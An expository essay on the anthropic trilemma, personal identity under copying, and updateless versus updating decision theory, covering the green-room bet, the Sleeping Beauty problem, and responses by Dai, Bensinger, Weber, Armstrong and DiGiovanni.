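One reader proposed a test for people who accept the third horn. A machine splits you in two, and a random draw sends one successor to a red room and the other to a green room. Ten minutes after they wake, the one in the red room begins fifty years of torture, and the one in the green room gets a speck of dust. Almost anyone would feel enormous relief at seeing green walls. The reader argued that, if the third horn is right, this relief is only a leftover human intuition rather than a rational response to having avoided future suffering.

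Whether that follows depends on what replaces the thread. If you care about people in proportion to how much they resemble you, the torture of the person in the red room should trouble you almost as much as your own, because he is nearly your exact duplicate. But if you care about the people who will develop out of you as you are now, relief makes sense, because everyone who will remember waking in the green room escapes the torture. The defenders of selfishness in 2009 appealed sometimes to likeness and sometimes to causal descent, which identify the same person in ordinary life but not in this case.

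Another commenter suggested measuring the concern with a bet. The person in the green room may toss a fair coin. Heads swaps the two punishments and tails leaves them in place, but tossing the coin makes the torture slightly milder either way. Someone who valued both copies equally would toss the coin for even a tiny improvement, since one copy is tortured regardless. The commenter thought that essentially no human would, because our own pain is so much more real to us. If the rooms look the same and neither copy knows which one faces torture, the decision is easy, because each has a 50% chance of torture with or without the toss, and the toss makes the torture milder.

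However, a commenter in another thread showed that selfish relief can make a person inconsistent. Suppose a machine will copy you and randomly label the copies A and B. A can press a button and be tortured, or refuse and let B be tortured for longer. Before the copying, you want A to press, since you could turn out to be either one. Once A knows his label, pressing only gets him tortured. The commenter thought that a consistent person would press, and would therefore have to mind every copy's torture equally. Someone who cares only about his own line of descent will break the plan he made before the copying, the kind of reversal that troubled Armstrong's chocolate traders.

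### Ninety-nine copies and one estate

That thread discussed a March 2010 story by the LessWrong user rwallace. In the story's future society, the law allows a hundred instances of each person, but the original owns all the property. A customer, whom a critic later called Joe, orders his full allowance of 99 copies. A machine makes them one at a time, always from the original, and each copy learns its number.

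Joe wants to keep his estate, but if his chance of remaining the original halves with each of the 99 copies, it ends up at 0.5⁹⁹. This seems absurd to him, because one of the hundred people will be the original. For an extra fee, the company offers a prototype that makes all 99 copies at once. Joe pays, expecting a 1% chance, and finds he is the original. A friend then looks up the specifications and learns that the prototype takes nearly three milliseconds per copy. The copies were therefore not simultaneous, and the friend insists that Joe's chance was 0.5⁹⁹ after all. Joe replies that three milliseconds is too short to notice and that perhaps the true figure is in between.

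Both machines produce the same hundred people. Since a few milliseconds can hardly matter this much, rwallace concluded that anticipation is not a fundamental feature of the world. Life isn't fundamental either, so whether a virus is alive need not have a unique answer, even though a person is clearly alive and a rock clearly isn't. Similarly, "Which one will I be?" has a good answer when each person has one successor, but may have none after copying.

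rwallace argues that the trilemma then disappears. On this view, the lottery trick fails because the player ends up as a winner in no more branches than before, and if "winning" means anything else, the question has no definite answer. But Yudkowsky was asking what the player should expect to experience during the ten seconds when a trillion winners look at their screens, not who ends up with the money, which nobody had disputed.

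Elsewhere rwallace was willing to count such moments. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter wakes a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember any earlier waking. When she wakes, she must say how probable heads is. Her answer should be 1/3, according to rwallace, because two thirds of her waking moments follow tails. By the same method, 99.9% of the waking moments at five seconds in the lottery belong to winners.

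In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma*, the critic blamed Joe's arithmetic instead. After the second copying, the original and the second copy should each expect a 50% chance of hearing that he is the second copy. The first copy should expect no chance of this, because he already knows he is the first. Multiplying the 50% from each round gives 25%, a figure the critic thought was meaningless.

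This is a good account of what each man should believe when he wakes. But Joe asked beforehand, and if he has a single thread of the kind Grace described, he multiplied correctly. Counting people instead conflicts with the odds at the first copying. Of the hundred people at the end, 99 remember learning after that copying that they were still the original, but the chance of learning this was only 1/2 at the time. Bostrom's answer to the lottery has the same conflict.

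One commenter noted that the later copies' memory of this is false, since they did not exist at the first step. If that means they were never Joe, then having Joe's memories is not enough to have been Joe, which is a serious problem for the 2009 bundle view.

### Why the question persists

Someone who denies that the thread exists still needs to explain why people feel so sure of it. A commenter in 2009 compared the dispute to the free will debate, where pointing out that physics governs the brain is correct but does not explain what happens when people make a choice.

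Kaj Sotala (2013), in *An attempt to dissolve subjective expectation and personal identity*, looked for the explanation in how brains make decisions. Sotala proposed that humans have two systems: an older one that learns from rewards and chooses actions by predicting what the organism will experience, and a newer one that reasons about an abstract model of the world. In Sotala's account, the older system kept control of most behaviour because a single false assumption can lead abstract reasoning to a disastrous conclusion. The older system therefore needs some representation of whose experiences it is predicting. In a summary that Sotala preferred to the original, a commenter called Giles wrote that if an engineer adds a planner to a reward learner, the planner's model must label one object "self", or the learner cannot specify what the planner should optimise.

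Sotala used this to answer Yudkowsky's point about the losing ticket. If Yudkowsky reprogrammed himself to care only about the winners, the losing copies would have goals that referred to nothing. A computer program might crash, but a brain would probably go back to the last set of goals that worked, and the losers would experience this as disappointment. On this account, their disappointment is not evidence of a thread.

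As support, Sotala described a friend who had reached a stage in meditation where he could switch off the sense of being someone who has experiences, or attach it to a flower vase. His brain kept building a new self, and he behaved much like anyone else. This is one person's report, and the friend admitted he might be making some of it up.

A reader, Elithrion, doubted that evolved reasoning divides so neatly into two systems, and Sotala agreed that the real arrangement must be messier. Another, abramdemski, pointed out that any agent with sensors has to know which part of its model it is, so it would need the label "self" even without an older system. In *Lesswrong Philosophy and Personal Identity*, a commenter who appears to be Sotala later wrote that most readers had seen progress but not a solution. That seems fair, since the theory gives a plausible reason why people cannot stop anticipating,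 but someone about to become two people, each with an equal claim to the label, still doesn't know what to expect.

### Expecting both

In 2024 Rob Bensinger, another LessWrong writer, described a teleporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy in an identical room on a space station. Until the traveller leaves the room, nothing in his brain depends on whether the machine worked. Bensinger argued that there is therefore no physical basis for saying that the traveller will have the next experience if the machine fails but somebody else will have it if it works. In his view, anyone who fears the teleporter is imagining a ghost that watches the brain from outside and might get left behind.

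If a machine instead turns one Rob into two, both have the same relation to him that his self a moment later normally has. Bensinger concluded that "You should anticipate having both experiences". He meant that each successor would see one room and feel that he had just been the earlier Rob, not that one mind would see both rooms at once. The philosopher Zuboff (1990) had defended a more radical view, on which the same person has both bodies and "will experience both awakenings".

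You can sometimes decide what to do without knowing which future person will be you. One commenter imagined that a school copies you so that one successor can sit a physics exam and the other a chemistry exam. You should clearly study for both, whichever exam "you" will take.

Several readers thought Bensinger had dismissed the alternatives too quickly. One said that if someone destroyed the Mona Lisa and later rebuilt it atom by atom, the result would be a copy, even though nothing in the paint recorded the fact. A person's identity, the reader argued, could also depend on physical history without requiring a nonphysical soul. Another suspected that the dispute was about the meaning of "I will see". Bensinger replied that people who refuse to upload their minds to a computer expect oblivion, and that this fear is about experience rather than words.

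The lottery poses a harder problem for Bensinger's answer. One commenter said that the puzzles in *The Anthropic Trilemma* still seemed quite mysterious. Another described a quantum coin that lands heads about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ tosses. On the many-worlds interpretation, some successor of the person tossing the coin sees heads, so by Bensinger's reasoning that person should anticipate both results. Yet any sane person would expect tails. An account of anticipation therefore has to give the two results different weights, which the answer "both" does not do.

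Bensinger came close to supplying them when a reader asked about a universe large enough to contain stray duplicates of him. He answered that many more of his immediate futures would be in his bedroom than in Beijing. But if the number of futures matters, so do the trillion winners in Yudkowsky's lottery, and people would again have the "psychic powers" to make themselves expect to win by arranging to be copied if they do.

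### Streams that fork

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what makes it rational to care specially about a future person. If you divide into two people, Lefty and Righty, neither is identical to you, but each has everything that matters in ordinary survival. Yet Parfit also thought that anticipation seems to require identity, since you can dread having your own pain but not your child's. In *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*, Clas Weber tried to resolve this tension.

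On Weber's account, you anticipate an experience if you imagine having it from the inside and assume that it lies in your future and is phenomenally continuous with your present experience. Phenomenal continuity is the way each moment of a toothache or a long note on a flute runs into the next. It also has to hold across dreamless sleep, so Weber counts two streams of experience as continuous if the brain that produced them could have filled the gap between them with experience.

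Anticipation does not require identity. If you know that Lefty will wake in a red room and get a flu jab, you can anticipate the red room and the needle. You can also anticipate Righty's morning, but you cannot anticipate both mornings at once, because you would have to imagine a divided consciousness.

Weber's account conflicts with the bundle view of 2009. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Bernard Williams, a brain zap erases your memories, beliefs and character but leaves your stream of consciousness unbroken. Someone will then torture the person who remains. He shares none of your bundle, but most people would dread his pain and accept a little pain now to spare him. Weber thought they would be right.

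Weber also disagrees with Bensinger about duplicates. He holds that if Martians scanned you tonight and built an atom-for-atom copy on Mars, you could pity the copy but not anticipate its experiences. This depends on his assumption that phenomenal continuity requires the same underlying neural architecture to continue. He does not argue for that assumption at length, and Bensinger's teleporter challenges it, since the copy would feel no break.

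That assumption determines whether Yudkowsky's player can anticipate her copies' experiences. If her trillion copies are like the duplicate on Mars, she cannot, and making them gives her no psychic powers. If copying a program is more like dividing into Lefty and Righty, she can anticipate each winner's ten seconds. But Weber's conditions determine only which experiences she can anticipate, not their probabilities.

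*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) raises similar questions with the example of two conscious AI neighbours, Shriya and Alaleh, who back themselves up every year. According to the essay, backup and splitting would change the significance of identity and death in ways that our present concepts cannot handle. Suppose an accident destroys Shriya's processors eleven months after her last backup, so that the restored Shriya remembers nothing of those months. On Bensinger's view, the Shriya of backup day could look forward to waking on the new processors, while the Shriya of the day before the accident has a successor who resembles her less closely. On Weber's view, neither can look forward to it unless the new processors can continue the old stream.

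## The green-room bet and the case for updateless decisions

Someone who cannot tell which future person she will be can still choose a plan for all of them. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, builds on this idea. An agent using UDT follows the policy that was best by its starting probabilities, without revising them in response to observations.

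Dai's agent is a program whose input contains all its memories and sensory data. It also has a list of programs that might describe the universe, a starting probability for each, and preferences about how they run. For each possible output, it works out what would happen if every copy with this input gave that output, then gives the one with the highest expected utility. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes this as being "all your copies at once", so the agent never has to work out which copy it is.

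In one of Dai's examples, a very reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. After heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. After tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads keeps its money, because it can no longer receive the $10,000. A UDT agent pays, because a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, before the toss.

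UDT agents can still learn. In another example, an agent draws balls from an urn of five red and five white balls, and states the probability of red before each draw. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is the same answer ordinary updating gives. UDT and ordinary updating can differ when a choice in one situation affects what happens in another, as with Omega, or when many copies make the same choice.

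### Eighteen green rooms

In early September 2009, Yudkowsky used a bet among copies to argue against anthropic updates, in which people revise a probability because they exist or because they find themselves in one situation among several copies. His "coin" is a binary digit of pi that you haven't worked out. If it is 1 (heads), an experimenter wakes 18 copies of you in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0 (tails), the numbers are reversed.

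You wake in a green room. Nine times as many copies see green after heads as after tails, so the probability of heads seems to rise from 50% to 90%. SIA gives this answer, and so does SSA if the reference class contains all the copies, because there are twenty copies whether the coin lands heads or tails.

The experimenter then asks everyone in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one. The exchange goes ahead only if they all say yes. You care about all the copies equally, and you know that the others will answer as you do.

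Yudkowsky gave a second version for an agent that cares only about paperclips. If everyone in a green room accepts, the experimenter makes one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails.

| Bet | Result after heads | Result after tails | Expected value at 90% heads | Expected value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = +$12 | 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 | +$5.60 | −$20 |
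| Paperclips | +1 | −3 | +0.6 | −1 |

In the green room you want to accept the bet, but beforehand you would want all your copies to refuse it. Yudkowsky inferred that agents who make anthropic updates will modify themselves to stop. The paperclip version shows that the conflict doesn't depend on selfishness or on how anyone adds up the welfare of copies.

He found this kind of argument compelling but disliked its implication. If finding yourself in one situation rather than another is not evidence, you can't use your orderly experience to deny that you are a Boltzmann brain. He also didn't want to build an AI that reached that conclusion, and asked whether some form of inference could reject it without relying on subjectivity.

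### Twenty people and two buckets

A reader called Psy-Kosh showed that the conflict does not depend on copying. Twenty different people meet and agree on a strategy. A coin flip then selects one of two buckets, one with 18 green marbles and 2 red, the other with 2 green and 18 red. Each person draws a marble and keeps it, and everyone with a green marble votes on Yudkowsky's bet. The numbers are the same as before, but drawing a green marble is ordinary evidence for the mostly green bucket, so if Yudkowsky's argument refuted anthropic updates, it would also refute ordinary updating.

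One commenter tried to avoid this by saying that someone was bound to draw green, so the group learns nothing when it happens. But the same commenter described a smaller case that makes this hard to accept as a general rule. Two people each draw one of two marbles. One marble is green, and the other is green if a coin landed heads and red if it landed tails. Whoever draws red knows that the coin landed tails, so people can learn from their own marble. Psy-Kosh thought that someone who draws green should likewise assign heads a probability of 2/3, even if the voting rules make it best to act as though nobody had updated.

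The voting rules do cause the conflict between planning and updating. Suppose the experimenter picks one of the twenty people at random and makes the paperclip bet only if that person has a green marble and accepts. Beforehand, accepting is worth ½ × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3), or +0.3 paperclips. A chosen person with a green marble is 90% sure of heads, expects +0.6 paperclips, and accepts, so planning and updating agree.

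When everyone votes, the updated calculation counts the same paperclip once for each person who sees green. If the coin lands heads in one run and tails in another, 18 of the twenty people who see green are in the run that gains a paperclip, and two are in the run that loses three. Their average is (18 × 1 − 2 × 3)/20, or +0.6, but the two runs together lose two paperclips.

Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each voter should take only a share of the responsibility, 1/18 after heads and 1/2 after tails. The expected value is then

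0.9 × (1/18) × 1 − 0.1 × (1/2) × 3 = 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.1.

The voter now refuses while still being 90% sure of heads. The expected value is −0.1, a tenth of the −1 expected beforehand, because ten people on average see green. Yudkowsky's first reaction to the rule was "Ewwww", and it is awkward, since any one person's refusal would stop the dollar bet. But it shows that his inference needs a further premise, that agents who update also credit themselves with the whole group's decision. Agents who do both have a reason to change how they choose by binding themselves, but the 90% may still be correct.

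### What the trilemma added

Yudkowsky published *The Anthropic Trilemma* in late September, after both Dai's proposal and the green-room bet, so it did not start the updateless programme. Dai later wrote that puzzles about anthropic reasoning had first led him to UDT. The trilemma added the question of what the player in the lottery will see when she opens her eyes, which arises even if she has no decision to make.

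Dai replied under the post that anticipation and the sense of continuity are evolutionary adaptations, which will become maladaptive once people can copy and merge minds. The dilemma would not arise if evolution had given us UDT instead. UDT also does not use self-locating probabilities, and Dai thought that anyone who gives these up must also give up probabilities of future experience. He imagined a forgetful driver who chooses whether to turn off at an intersection and then sees which intersection it is. The driver's probability of seeing a given intersection should equal his probability of already being there.

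But Dai admitted that people cannot simply switch to UDT, because many of their preferences are about what they expect to experience. Suppose someone is going to torture you in an hour. Should you make as many copies of yourself as you can, none of whom will be tortured, to reduce your anticipation of pain? If you made 999 copies and divided your anticipation equally among all thousand people, your expected chance of torture would fall to one in a thousand, but one person would suffer as much as before. You can't use UDT to judge whether this is an improvement until you decide how much you value each outcome.

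Dai considered settling such questions by choosing whichever preferences would bring the most evolutionary success. But success depends on which parts of reality one counts. In worlds where the lottery numbers always match the digits of pi, the agents who expect this are the ones who succeed. Dai hoped that some natural measure over reality would help, but he didn't have one.

Yudkowsky rejected UDT because people can use it to decide what to do but not to predict what they will see next. Dai asked why this mattered for a friendly AI (one that reliably serves human values), as long as the AI knew what to do. Yudkowsky replied, "Because I care about what I see next." A friendly AI would therefore have to care about it too, or about whatever he ought to care about instead.

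He also objected that UDT still gives weight to impossibilities such as 2 + 2 = 5. Dai answered that his agent should update on its own calculations but not on outside input. This addresses the arithmetic objection but not the main one. Another participant, Nesov, proposed that the AI should use UDT while people continue to anticipate as before, since the AI can look after a person's past and future selves without first-person anticipation. However, the AI would still need to know how much each of a trillion copies matters.

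Twelve years later, when a reader asked about the puzzle, Dai knew of no significant progress and had mostly stopped working on it.

### From probability to ethics

Dai wrote that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". His example was Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher, who favours a cosmological theory because it implies a trillion times as many observers. Suppose an experiment to test the theory costs a dollar, and skipping it will lead to a fatal power-plant explosion if the theory is false. A UDT agent keeps the theory and its rival at 50% each. If the theory is true, a trillion times as many copies of the agent make the decision, so skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar for each person it kills. The choice then depends on whether a trillion one-dollar savings outweigh a death. Dai was unsure whether to adjust his ethics to fit his views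 on probability or the other way round.

One critic objected that this only hides the problem, because someone who took part in many copying experiments would observe definite frequencies, which a theory ought to predict. Dai replied with a case in which frequencies are a bad guide. In each round, an experimenter makes two copies of person A, called B and C, and asks all three to guess whether they are A. The experimenter then reveals the labels, makes one more copy of each person, and gives cake to the new copies of those who guessed correctly. Finally, the experimenter deletes everyone except A.

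The survivor always remembers having been A. Yet guessing "not A" earns two cakes a round, while guessing "A" earns one. The critic called it cheating to remove observers from the count and pointed out that a third of all the people who learn their labels are A. The reply is fair, but it shows that someone has to choose whom to count before there is a frequency to predict.

Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) makes the ethical choice explicit. In his version of the problem, Sleeping Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and at each waking she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. To decide the highest price she would pay, she leaves the probability of tails at 1/2 and asks which policy she would have wanted before going to sleep.

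If she adds up the gains of her different wakings, the policy is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should pay up to £2/3. If she averages them, it is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

and she should pay up to £1/2. These are the prices one would expect from people who put tails at 2/3 and 1/2. The disagreement about probability has become a disagreement about whether to add or average, the same choice that faced Armstrong's chocolate traders.

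Personal identity matters again if Beauty is selfish. Suppose only one of two otherwise identical people, Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, exists after heads, and both exist after tails. If Beauty identifies with one body, she ignores the heads world in which only Snow White exists, and should pay up to £2/3. If she identifies with whoever has her psychology, she counts Snow White's loss as her own, and should pay only up to £1/2. Armstrong suspected that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who could change their definition of it would want to.

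### Updating without a plan

Anthony DiGiovanni defended anthropic updates in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. An agent who follows it considers what her copies will probably do, while one who follows causal decision theory considers only what her own act causes.

The case against such agents uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. DiGiovanni took his example from the philosopher Rachael Briggs. For example, on Sunday Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which is worth $1.50 on average. At each waking, she can take a bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she follows SIA and knows she will make the same choice at both wakings, this second bet is worth ⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × $12, or about $1.67. But if she takes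 every bet, she loses $2 whichever way the coin lands.

DiGiovanni replied that if Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she wakes believing that tails is likely and has no reason to choose as though it were still Sunday. He also thought it strange to adjust one's beliefs about a coin according to one's decision theory or concern for other people. On the trilemma, he accepted that agents like his might try to manage what they will observe by making copies, but he didn't think this raised a different kind of objection.

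He added that declining to update can also conflict with planning. Suppose that one of ten people, chosen at random, gets a red jacket after heads, and all ten get one after tails. Each person in red is offered a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone in red who still gives heads a 50% chance and cares only about herself accepts, expecting to gain 50 cents. But if she had evaluated that policy before the jackets were handed out, she would have expected to lose 40 cents. A UDT agent avoids this conflict by following the policy that looked best beforehand, so the example counts only against people who decline to update but still decide case by case.

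One commenter objected that DiGiovanni's position double-counts Beauty's two wakings after tails, like adding the red twice when mixing purple paint. She can account for them in the probabilities or in the payoffs, but if she does both, her betting odds will be wrong. DiGiovanni answered that he had never aimed to match the best advance plan.

Another commenter, apparently Dai, argued that updating agents would still modify themselves to become updateless. They might expect their future selves to act against their present wishes, yet be unable to choose a detailed policy now because those future selves will know more. Most agents in the universe would then descend from ones that had stopped updating, which would be odd if updating were correct. DiGiovanni agreed that agents would modify themselves, but said the modification would preserve whatever they had learned beforehand. He added that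 he was not bound by a predecessor's choices, though other agents might be.

The commenter then asked why an agent should stop at its present probabilities. If your fifteen-year-old self would have made the same resolution on hearing the argument, the commenter reasoned, you could act as if he had. DiGiovanni did not think he had made a mistake that needed correcting. The exchange supports Yudkowsky's prediction that agents will bind themselves, but it does not settle which starting probabilities they should keep.

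Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) centers on that choice. Soto argued that agents face a trade-off between using new information and preventing others from exploiting their response to it. They must use their starting beliefs to settle this trade-off, and agents with different beliefs may make incompatible commitments. Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents do learn, since they respond to information as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed but said the past self must still decide in advance which responses to allow.

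A commenter proposed updating on calculations but not on observations, as Dai had suggested in 2009. Under this rule, you would use the digit of pi in the green room if you had worked it out yourself. Soto doubted that calculations can be sharply distinguished from observations, or that all other agents would respect the distinction. These problems are less serious for Yudkowsky's copies, who start with the same beliefs and want the same things.

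Recent papers on Sleeping Beauty still disagree about what bets can prove. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) argued that Beauty should not simply maximise the expected value of her bets. Under a strategy that is optimal in the long run, the best plan beforehand is also the best one on waking. A Dutch book then works against her if she puts the probability of heads at 1/2, but not if she puts it at 1/3. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2 against an earlier Dutch book, which Briggs had said works only against someone who also follows causal decision theory. The paper rejects that theory for this problem.

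In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni objected to starting from a verdict about what to do and using it to justify claims about how to decide. Yudkowsky's green-room argument does this if he takes the refusal of the bet as given and concludes from it that the 90% was wrong. The commenter with the purple paint had defended the opposite standard, that the correct betting odds are the ones that systematically win.
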